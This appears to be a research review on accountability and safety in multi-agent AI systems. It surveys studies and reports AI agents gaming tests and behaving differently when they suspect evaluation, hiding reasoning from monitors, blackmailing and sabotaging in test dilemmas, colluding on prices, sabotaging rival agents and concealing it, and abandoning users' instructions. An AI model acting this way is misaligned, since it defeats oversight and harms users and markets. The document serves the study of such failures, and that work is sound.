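- Attributability: only those whose actions affect the outcome can bear responsibility for it.
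- Foreseeability: nobody's share can be larger than the probability of the outcome, given their own action and what they knew.
- Non-vacuity: at least one share must reach a set minimum.
- Completeness: the shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns loops of influence that include both humans and AI agents. In the office, the manager might read the budget sheet and adjust the purchasing agent's instructions, and the finance agent might then record the new orders in the sheet, completing a loop of three. Tibebu and Shemtaga score each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two fractions. One measures how far the agent's actions come from its own policy rather than a human-aligned one, and the other measures how far its beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score in the smallest loop and k the number of humans and AI agents in that loop.

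The proof takes an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect, so that attributability puts all the responsibility on them. A lemma says that no member can foresee this outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability condition, their shares then add up to at most k(1 − Λ). Completeness requires a total of 1, which is impossible when

Λ > 1 − 1/k

For a loop of three members, the threshold is about 0.67. At an autonomy of 0.7, each member can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility, which leaves at least a tenth that nobody bears. Tibebu and Shemtaga work through two examples, a hospital system with a score of 0.175 and a trading system with a score of 0.621. Both are below the threshold, and the trading system crosses it only when they raise its agents' autonomy. They assigned these scores themselves, and they say that their 3,000 simulated systems check only the model's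 internal consistency.

The conditions fit real cases poorly. If a driver's speeding carries a 1% risk of a crash and the driver then crashes, completeness requires a share of 1 because the driver is the only cause, but foreseeability allows only 0.01. The conditions therefore contradict each other even for one human with no AI involved. The same happens with any harm that was unlikely beforehand, as most serious accidents are. Tibebu and Shemtaga trace the foreseeability condition to a principle in tort law that ties liability to the probability that the defendant's action caused the harm. That probability is close to 1 after the crash, but their condition uses the probability, beforehand, that harm would follow.

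The lemma also has a gap, because it treats an agent's independence from its supervisor as a limit on what anyone can foresee. An agent that forms its beliefs entirely on its own may still be predictable, for example if it places the same order every Thursday. An inequality in the paper's appendix includes a term for how likely the outcome was anyway, but the final bound leaves that term out.

Real deployments also have people outside the loop who affect it, such as the owner who chose the model and set the spending limit. The conditions don't require that a human bear any of the blame. A division could meet all four by blaming only the AI agents, which would leave the victim nobody to sue. Courts often avoid having to divide blame by using joint and several liability, which lets a victim recover the full loss from any one of the responsible parties. The theorem therefore gives little reason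 to think that autonomous agents make accountability impossible. It does show the difficulty of requiring individuals' shares to track their foresight and still add up to the whole. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the impossibility disappears if the collective can count as the cause.

### The group as the responsible party

List has long argued that some collectives can be agents. In the interview with Franklin and Rachman, List gives three conditions for being an agent: having some representation of the environment, having goals, and being able to act on the environment to pursue them. A well-organised company meets these conditions, while a crowd moving through a square does not. In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) argues that a group that meets them can bear responsibility over and above that of its members. Corporate liability already works like this, since a court can make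 a company pay when no employee or director is individually liable.

An orchestrator with twenty sub-agents on one task is a plausible group agent by these criteria, because it has a common goal, a plan and the means to carry it out. The three office agents look more like the crowd, because they share files but have separate jobs. Treating them as a single agent would lead an investigator to look for a common plan when there was none.

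The main worry about extending responsibility to groups of AI agents is that it could obscure which humans are responsible. A firm that deployed a swarm of agents could blame the swarm and pay nothing. A court can seize a company's assets, but a swarm normally has none, and List (2021) asks how anyone would sanction it. List proposes that regulators allow autonomous AI in high-stakes settings only if its designers have made it moral or an agreement transfers liability to fill any responsibility gap. A reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that such agreements fill the gap only where there are independent grounds for holding the group responsible.

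This problem is easier to solve when all the AI agents belong to one company. The company is a group agent with assets, so a court can hold it liable without deciding whether its AI agents form a group agent of their own. The problem is harder when the agents belong to different owners, as with the two sellers' pricing agents.

### From possible to probable

A counterexample shows that safe agents can make an unsafe system, but not how often they do. Spera comes closest to measuring how often this happens. Of 900 recorded runs from two benchmarks in which software used several tools, 42.6% contained a step that needed more than one capability at once. That shows how common such steps are, but not how often the combination of capabilities produced something forbidden. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) goes much further and calls the pattern of interaction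 "the primary determinant" of whether such systems will be safe. Only measurements on real systems could support that ranking of causes.

The off-switch result also assumes an idealised agent that calculates expected payoffs, which language models are not known to do. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* analyses agents that learn what a human wants by cooperating with them. It finds that corrigibility can fail even for a single idealised agent if the game is played more than once, if the human is not fully rational, or if asking for feedback reduces the payoff.

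Under other assumptions, safe agents do make a safe system, and an organisation can impose some of these assumptions. It can check two agents' combined permissions before connecting them. It can also remove the option to act without approval. If only the marketing manager's account can launch a campaign, neither advertising agent can launch its own first, even if it thinks the other's campaign is poor. An organisation can't make the values of its agents' actions simply add together, and it can't easily make the human overseer infallible, although waiting would then never be worse than acting in the off-switch game.

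## Experiments on single agents in changing contexts

Language models are less consistent than the idealised agents in the off-switch game, which always make the same decision when they hold the same beliefs. Researchers have measured this inconsistency mostly by testing one agent alone and changing one thing about its task or context.

### The same task, run again

An agent's behavior can vary even when its context stays the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Anthropic models on a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut. Over repeated runs with the same prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut 34% of the time and the earlier Fable 5.1 took it 57% of the time. The consistency formula of Rabanser and colleagues, (2p − 1)², converts these rates to scores of about 0.10 and 0.02 out of 1. A single run of Fable 5.2 would probably have been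 honest, but it would have been little help in predicting the next one.

In their own tests, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in different orders. The order may not matter much for an agent working alone. In the office, the finance agent may edit the budget sheet while the purchasing agent is working, so a purchasing agent that reads the sheet before making a purchase may act on different information from one that reads it afterwards.

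Repeating a test lets testers put an upper limit on how often something happens. Suppose the purchasing agent asks for approval in all of 500 test runs. If it skipped approval at a rate p, the chance of 500 clean runs would be (1 − p)⁵⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.6%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 0.6%. An office that placed 5,000 such orders a year might still see up to 30 without approval, and the limit holds only for the context that the testers repeated.

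### A different name for the same agent

Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording a task without changing its meaning often affects how agents perform, though it should not. The agents they tested handled tool failures fairly well but had more trouble with rephrased instructions.

Part of the reported sensitivity to prompt format may come from how researchers mark answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave seven models questions from six benchmarks in twelve prompt formats. Much of the variation came from rigid scoring, which marked correct answers as wrong if the model phrased them unexpectedly. When another language model judged the answers by their meaning, scores varied much less and the models' rankings became more stable. This is reassuring for questions with a known answer, but less so for actions, because whether an agent sent an order doesn't depend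 on how its answer is marked.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how changing only an AI's name affected its actions. They put Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in a fictional scenario where it could sabotage cancer research to serve its own goals. The AI in the story was called Claude in one version and had a randomly chosen name in others. The model misbehaved a good deal even when called Claude, and markedly more under the other names. They suspect that a different name detaches the model from the character that its safety training shaped.

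Businesses often rename agents. If the office renamed its purchasing agent "Buyer", few people would think to report the change, and IMDA's list of reasons to reopen a review does not obviously include it. Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, and newer models may be less sensitive to their names. But testing an agent under its deployed name takes little effort, and testers can easily add several other names.

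### Long conversations and long tasks

Agents usually work on tasks that take many steps, and people often give them the details a few at a time. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code and solving maths problems, and split each one into pieces. A simulated user then revealed at most one piece per turn. Across more than 200,000 simulated conversations, 15 models scored on average 39% lower than when they received the whole instruction at once.

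Laban and colleagues also gave the models all the pieces together as a list in one message. This lowered their scores very little, so most of the loss came from spreading the information over several turns. Across repeated runs of the same instruction, spreading the information out lowered a model's score in its better runs by only about 15%, but more than doubled the gap between its better and worse runs. The models tended to guess at details they did not yet have, propose a full solution too early and then stick to it.

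These models date from early 2025 or before, so the size of the drop is probably out of date, but the mechanism is still a plausible concern for the office. A purchasing agent that learns on Monday that someone wants forty chairs could settle on a plan before it learns on Tuesday that the budget is frozen. Laban and colleagues advise users to gather everything they have told the model and start a new conversation. A handoff can do the same for an agent if the summary is accurate, but in the chair order the approval went wrong in the summary.

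Length also affects the kind of mistake a model makes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ran models repeatedly on the same problems and divided their error into bias, which recurs in every run, and variance, which differs between runs:

error = bias² + variance

incoherence = variance / error

An incoherence of 0 means the model always fails in the same way, and 1 means its failures have no consistent direction. On multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and safety tests, failures became more incoherent the longer the models spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied by experiment, but in several cases larger models were more incoherent.

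Long tasks are often hard, and difficulty alone could produce this pattern. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same problem, and the longer attempts were still more incoherent. Incoherence is also only variance's share of the error, so a more incoherent model can be safer. If an improved model cut bias² from 0.08 to 0.02 and variance from 0.04 to 0.03, its total error would fall from 0.12 to 0.05, while its incoherence would rise from 33% to 60%.

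The distinction still matters for choosing controls. If an agent always skips approval for orders from one supplier, a single test with that supplier will reveal it, but an agent that skips approval at random in one long task out of two hundred may well pass a short series of tests. Running the agent several times and taking the most common answer removes much of the variance. This works for a forecast or a draft but not for a payment, because each run would pay the invoice again. For payments, a check outside the model is more useful because it works equally well against both kinds of failure.

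### Signs of a test

A test may itself change a model's context if the model can recognise it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs of one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be in an evaluation. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the same set of findings includes a Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, that wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents wrote down much less of their reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching.

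A model may consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it may act as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) distinguishes awareness of a test from invariance, which means behaving the same way regardless. A model that was fully aware and fully invariant would pose no problem for testers. Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 suggest that it is not fully invariant. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, readings of the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema points out that Anthropic did not report the direction or size of the effect.

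peralice measured both on the honeypot by adding one line to the prompt, which announced that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%, which could easily be chance. Nobody would see such a blunt announcement in ordinary work, and peralice calls the results, which took a couple of days to collect, very tentative. Even so, one sentence that changed nothing about the task removed about four-fifths of the cheating.

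The same post contains a hint that honeypots may now make Fable 5.2 look better behaved than it is. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. But when peralice gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary coding task with an unintended flaw in its scoring, the model exploited it. Overall, Fable 5.2 seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak scoring about as much as Opus 5.5. If that holds up, a buyer who compared the two models only on honeypots would overestimate how much they differ in ordinary work.

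The cost to a forecast can be put in numbers. Let q be the share of test runs in which the model suspects a test, r_s its rate of unapproved orders when it suspects one, and r_u its rate when it does not. Then:

test rate = q · r_s + (1 − q) · r_u

On the most damaging reading of the AISI figure, q is 0.96, so only 20 of 500 test runs show how the model behaves when it suspects nothing. If all 500 runs are clean, the testers can be fairly confident that r_s is below about 0.6%, but the 20 runs without suspicion only rule out values of r_u above about 14%. If suspicion makes no difference to the model, all 500 runs count towards both rates and the tighter limit applies to both, but the testers cannot tell from the test score alone whether suspicion makes a difference.

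Suspicion can also make a model behave worse, if it concludes that the people it is dealing with are fictional, so r_u need not be higher than r_s. Kutasov and colleagues think that Claude Sonnet 4 read their dilemmas as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as an AI in such a story might. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated replications of a July 2026 AISI security test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people. In the replications, the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, and it often attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would hurt real people. Nobody knows how often models suspect a test during real work. If an office agent did so 96% of the time, as it did in the test, the test would predict its behaviour at work better than it appears to.

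Testers can try to infer what a model believes from its internal activity as well as from what it writes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a tool that translates this activity into ordinary sentences. They used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Counting the times a model mentions a test will therefore miss some cases where it suspects one. Testers can also make tests harder to distinguish from real work by replaying real conversations, which gives a more accurate measure of misbehaviour, according to the research digest *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of may and june*.

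### Whether a trained disposition carries over

This variation would matter less if a model had a stable disposition that people could measure easily or instil through training. The simplest way to measure one is to ask the model. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave language models personality questionnaires designed for people, then tested behaviour such as risk-taking and sycophancy. The models' answers were fairly stable, and their traits correlated much as they do in people, but the answers did not reliably predict behaviour in the tasks. When the researchers assigned a model a personality, its answers shifted as intended while its behaviour changed little or inconsistently. Questionnaire scores are therefore weak grounds for granting an agent authority, such as access to a bank account.

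Training is more promising, and Kutasov and colleagues give the most detailed evidence that it can carry over to situations far from the ones it covers. They wanted to reduce what they call agentic misalignment, in which a model facing a fictional dilemma blackmails someone, sabotages research or frames a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of cases before the extra training. They then compared several sets of training examples, measuring their size in tokens (words or pieces of words).

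| Extra training | Amount of text | Rate of misalignment afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Chats in which the AI advises a user on the user's own dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

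Surprisingly, training on the chats in the last row worked as well as training on 28 times as much text that closely resembled the test, even though the model used no tools, took no actions and faced no temptation itself in them. The model trained on these advice chats also did best on a broader automated audit of its conduct, whereas direct training on dilemmas like those in the test had brought no such improvement.

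The reasoning seems to be what carried over. Kutasov and colleagues had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of misalignment was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training. In a separate experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, few of which involved blackmail, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Such gains also survived later training by trial and error.

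Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The post explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was turning to more immediate safety problems. By then, Claude and other models had aimed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

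These two views are compatible, and the earlier study contains evidence for both. Nearly all the safety training for the Claude 4 models consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is why the models misbehaved when they worked alone with tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost stopped blackmailing people. In situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. Lindsey's statement is a general judgement from practice, with less support from controlled comparisons, but it covers later models and a wider range of conduct.

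Earlier training also affects what a model learns from later training. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how the models should behave, then gave both the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. An auditor who inspected only the final stage of training could not have told them apart.

This makes a good score harder for certifiers to interpret. A developer can train an agent until it almost never misbehaves on a known test while barely changing its behaviour elsewhere, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect. Certifiers therefore need tests that the developer has not trained on. Even a real improvement only lowers the rate of misbehaviour and does not guarantee good behaviour in any particular context. Kutasov and colleagues say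 they can't rule out that the model would take harmful action on its own in situations they didn't test.

### Contexts that respond

In all of these experiments, the researchers controlled what the agent read, so they could change only the name or one line and see whether it mattered. Other agents would change many parts of the context at once and respond to what the agent did.

In the conversation experiments, the simulated user revealed pieces of an instruction that stayed the same however badly the model had gone wrong. In the office, by contrast, if the purchasing agent guessed on Monday that the chairs should be leather, the finance agent might set aside money for leather chairs, and by Tuesday the budget sheet would support the guess. Another agent might instead catch the mistake. The 39% drop doesn't show which is more likely, so it shouldn't be treated as the most or the least that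 a group of agents would lose.

Replaying recorded work includes messages that other agents wrote, but these are only usable until the agent under test does something the recorded agent didn't. If it emails the finance manager where the recorded agent filed a request, every later message in the recording follows from a request that was never made. Testers can score that one action, but then they have to stop or make up the later messages. A replay also can't fully show whether an agent acts differently because it has peers, so testing that requires an experiment with live peers.

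## Experiments on groups of agents

In the most direct experiment with live peers, researchers give the same job to one agent and to a team of agents, all running on the same model. If the results differ consistently, the difference must come from how the team divides the work and what its members tell each other.

### The same job, alone and in a team

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared AI organizations with individual agents on twelve tasks that set a business goal against an ethical one. Ten tasks were to write a consultant's proposal, and were based on cases where US federal agencies had acted against companies. One of these was to propose how a regional bank could grow its profits, and was based on the lender Countrywide Financial's $335 million settlement over discriminatory loans. The other two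 tasks were to write a news recommender for a site where false articles attracted more views, and a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

In the consultancy, each agent had a role, such as research director or cost analyst, and they emailed one another. The single agent received the same list of roles and played out the discussion by itself. Language models graded the proposals for business value and for ethics, meaning adherence to principles from Claude's constitution. "Less aligned" here means a lower ethics score. With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams scored higher than the single agent on business value and lower on ethics.

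An automated grader might simply reward cautious wording, so the researchers also asked people to rate 74 of the proposals by what would happen if a client carried them out. On a scale from 0 to 1, the raters gave the teams' proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' 0.72. The gap was somewhat wider in the automated grader's averages, which were 0.42 and 0.85. The raters were crowdworkers, so the results show that the grader agrees with lay opinion, but not whether it agrees with expert judgement.

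Part of the gap came from refusals, which were more common among single agents. When a lone agent refuses, the job ends. When an agent in a team refused, the willing agents stopped emailing it and passed their contributions to each other, so the agent that wrote the final proposal was less likely to refuse. This can happen without any agent changing its mind, so a tester who knew each agent's exact refusal rate could still overestimate how often the team would refuse.

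Refusals explain only about a fifth of the difference, since excluding them reduced the gap from 2.92 points to 2.27 on the original seven-point scale. Shen and colleagues attribute much of the rest to the division of labour. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, contributed without considering ethics and often ignored the concerns raised by agents with broad roles. In the news task, most single agents added fixed safeguards to their recommenders, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while the teams almost always left them out. In one run, an agent that had written a balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

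*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that looked more closely at the sepsis task. A project manager split the program into eight modules and gave each to a coding agent. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and it had to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each. Even if it discharged everyone else at $500 each, the average would be $1,445. The agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice, and in most of the study's tests, teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did.

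Srinivasan and colleagues tested diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to somebody else, as the explanation. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the assembled program was safe. When they noticed a failure, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job. Asking the agents to review each other's work did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any part of it. Another language model labelled the transcripts for these behaviours, so the labels may contain errors, but the success of the remedy is separate evidence for the explanation.

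A principal often wants an agent to stay within its assigned task. An office manager, for example, would not want a scheduling agent to rewrite the budget. But this restraint becomes a problem when no one is assigned to check the work as a whole.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, found a similar loss in a smaller experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They gave it ambiguous requests, such as a trip to a city that shares its name with several other places. The model asked what the user meant when it worked alone, but never asked in any of the four scenarios when it was the first agent in a travel or share-trading pipeline. Instead, it picked one meaning for the later agents to act on. Each scenario had only three runs. The model also had a job description in the pipeline but not when it worked alone, so a lone agent with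 the same job description might have guessed too.

### Agents that choose alike

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents making the same choice without being asked to. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents on the same model came online together to build a computer game. Eighteen of them each created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, and named it "mvp-game-loop".

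The agents did not need to copy each other for this to happen. In the earlier notation, each drew its action from π(a | c), and c was nearly the same for all of them. If that name has a probability of about 0.6 in this context, 30 agents will choose it about 18 times. A tester who ran one agent alone 30 times would probably have seen the name about as often. That test would have predicted the agents' choices correctly but would not have revealed the problem, because a branch name causes trouble only when someone else has already taken it.

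The agents also behaved alike on tasks that left more room for variety. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to build "something impressive" as its own project, over half chose one of two kinds of program. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned each other. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the others but all do better if everyone cooperates, the agents settled on one strategy and all defected at the same time.

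The most wasteful case involved a queue for computing jobs with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, and they wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117, or about one in 20,500. At the top rate, a single program would make 2.4 million requests in about 22 hours. In a test with one agent and an empty queue, the same program might have seemed excessive but harmless. A cap on each agent's requests would have prevented the flood even if nobody had predicted it.

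Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more than this, because they will have different histories and run on different companies' models. Different histories should increase variation, since they change c, but different models may increase it less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where two models were both wrong.

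| Set of answers | Models | Pairs giving the same wrong answer | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

As expected, models from the same company shared more of their errors. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and, where known, model design. One possible reason is that accurate models fail mainly on questions that have one very tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key. In that case, the overlap in errors comes partly from the questions, but it still makes one model a weaker check on another.

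These models date from mid-2025 or before, but a newer test suggests that the pattern persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of questions.

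Shared judgement can also affect people who deal with only one agent at a time. In a simulated job market, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 firms each rank applicants with a randomly chosen model and interview the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the rankings had been unrelated, the figure would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of this agreement is legitimate, since an unsuitable applicant should rank low everywhere. But no firm could tell from its own rankings how many of the applicants it rejected had no interview elsewhere.

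### Sellers that stop competing

Similar agents can also coordinate easily. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a pricing game where all paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private message channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading the public listings.

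The agreed minimum prices are clear evidence of collusion. The matching prices are weaker evidence, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices if they competed fiercely, though those prices would be close to cost. An authority monitoring such a market would therefore have to compare prices with costs, not just search the agents' messages.

Collusion was less regular in Huang and colleagues' experiments. Three sellers with a cost of 10 set prices over ten rounds and could message each other. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices kept rising or stayed high (15 or more).

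| Instructions to the sellers | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Maximise total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, with advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same advice, with a patient, long-term personality | 3 of 5 |

Five runs per row are too few to conclude that patience leads to collusion. If the last two sets of instructions had the same effect, all three of their collusive runs would still fall in the last row about 8% of the time. Identical instructions can lead to collusion in one run and competition in the next, as the table shows, so an organisation would learn little from testing its pricing agents only once.

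In another of their experiments, one agent had to pass a secret number to another while a third blocked any message that seemed to contain numbers. The fear was that the pair would agree on a code, but they never did in ten runs. The agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current models could do.

### Whom to believe

Agents that work from each other's reports have to decide which ones to trust. Anthropic tested this by having a model make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four sources. One source lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the model that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a careful model could identify the liar from the contradictions. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the accuracy of the Sonnet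 models fell to 62%. The sources followed a script, so the experiment tested one agent with simulated peers. An office could cheaply run a similar test before connecting its agents.

A second experiment, with real groups, posed the opposite problem. Four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that showed the other option was better were divided among them, so each agent knew something the others did not. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes, but groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent that had all the facts was right almost every time.

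Most of the groups did worse than chance, which was 50%. Yet nearly every model could make the decision, so the agents would all have scored very well if each had been tested with a complete file. The groups did badly because agents did not mention what only they knew, or gave way once a consensus had formed. Making agents more sceptical of their peers would protect them from liars, but it would also make them less willing to listen to a colleague with a decisive fact.

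A small cue about status can lead a group of agents to choose a worse plan over a better-supported one. Huang and colleagues built a chain of five agents to plan a patient's treatment. The second recommended the plan that clinical guidelines supported, and the third, which played a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. In ten runs without any mention of seniority, the final plan always followed the guidelines. In ten more, the researchers told the last two agents that the third was highly experienced, but also warned them that authorities can be wrong. The final plan followed the senior doctor's recommendation in all ten of those runs.

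This is an example of behaviour that is easy to predict within a context but very different across contexts. The same researchers' evidence that agents follow majorities is less convincing. They had a summarising agent decide whether a false news story was true, after hearing from seven agents that relied on popular sources and three that checked specialist ones. It wrongly accepted the story in six of ten runs, but in four of those six, the agents had judged the story false more often than true. In those four runs the summariser was not following the majority, though it may have given too much weight to popular sources.

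Safety instructions can work differently in a group. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, simulated a residence where ten agents lived under a supervisor who became steadily more coercive. Some agents were instructed to refuse harmful demands and protect the vulnerable. Fukui measured the outcome with a keyword-count index that rose with sexual content and private monologue and fell with protective language. As the share of instructed agents went from none to all, the average index fell from 1.27 to −1.22 in English but rose from −0.52 to 1.00 in Japanese. Fukui calls this reversal "alignment backfire" and suggests it happened because about 89% of the protective remarks in Japanese were general appeals to harmony, which left the coercion unchallenged, compared with 41% in English.

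The Japanese result calls for caution because each combination of language and share of agents with the instructions had 15 runs, Fukui had not fixed the hypothesis in advance, and a later study with three families of models found that the effect depended on the model. The index also counts an agent's private monologue as a sign of harm. On a more direct measure, the instructions seem to have helped in Japanese, since agents refused the supervisor's order to keep silent 74% of the time when all of them had the instructions and 52% when none did. The experiment provides stronger evidence that a group's response to safety instructions varies with language than that such instructions do harm. An office that works in several languages still has reason to test its agents in each.

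### Shared code and a contested server

In Anthropic's game-building experiment, swarms of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours per run, with a forum and a shared code repository. Agents submitted changes to the shared code for merging. The researchers tracked how many changes each swarm merged and how much agents worked on files that others had mostly written.

| Claude model | Changes merged | Work on shared files |
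|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 | Few, especially in large swarms | Agents used the same files, but their changes often conflicted |
| Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview | Most | Very little; agents kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most | Relatively high |

With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 changes and Opus 4.6 opened 980, and both left most of them unfinished. The second row shows that counting only merged changes can be a misleading way to measure coordination. By that count, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview seemed to work well together, but they had mostly avoided each other. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

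Groups do better where the work divides easily. In the same study, 45 agents running on Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws, shared what they learned and reviewed each other's findings. They found 266 flaws, while agents that searched separately found 21 using about a quarter as much computing effort. Much of the difference arose because the agents in the group could choose where to search. In code that both methods covered, they were about equally efficient. Only 12 findings were common to both methods, so each found flaws that the other missed.

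Anthropic also studied agents with incompatible goals, after seeing such a conflict in real use. It told three agents running on the same model to rewrite the software on one server, each in a different programming language. At first, none knew that the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work, sometimes disguising what they had done, and some locked the others out.

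In 120 episodes per model, Mythos 5 agents reached a truce 98% of the time, though sometimes after one agent had won by force and then given way. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide.

Agents sometimes agree to a truce that their principals would not want. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to hold a performance contest between the three programming languages. The agent assigned to Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The two losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions. This was better than sabotage, but nobody had authorised them to concede. Allowing only one agent at a time to change the server would have prevented the fight for every model, including those that were bad at making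 peace.

### Predicting a group from its members

Agents in the same context act so much alike that their behaviour should be easy to predict, yet the groups repeatedly did things that a test of one agent would not have suggested. These findings are compatible if prediction depends on the tester knowing which context to test. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) examined how much of the context a tester has to capture.

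They simulated social networks of 1,000 agents, each of which decided whether to share a political post after learning how many of the accounts it followed had done so. They also measured a single agent's behaviour separately. For every number of accounts followed, k, and every number that had shared, m, they put the question to the model 200 times and recorded how often it said yes:

f(m, k) = probability of sharing when m of k followed accounts have shared

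These responses usually rise gradually, unlike the thresholds in Granovetter's crowd, and they depend on more than the proportion m/k. An agent that saw 2 of 10 accounts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time, but one that saw 20 of 100 shared it between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. Using the full set of measurements, the researchers could predict how far posts would spread through the whole network, including the point at which a small start turned into a large cascade. Their predictions were wrong when they ignored k and used one average response for every agent.

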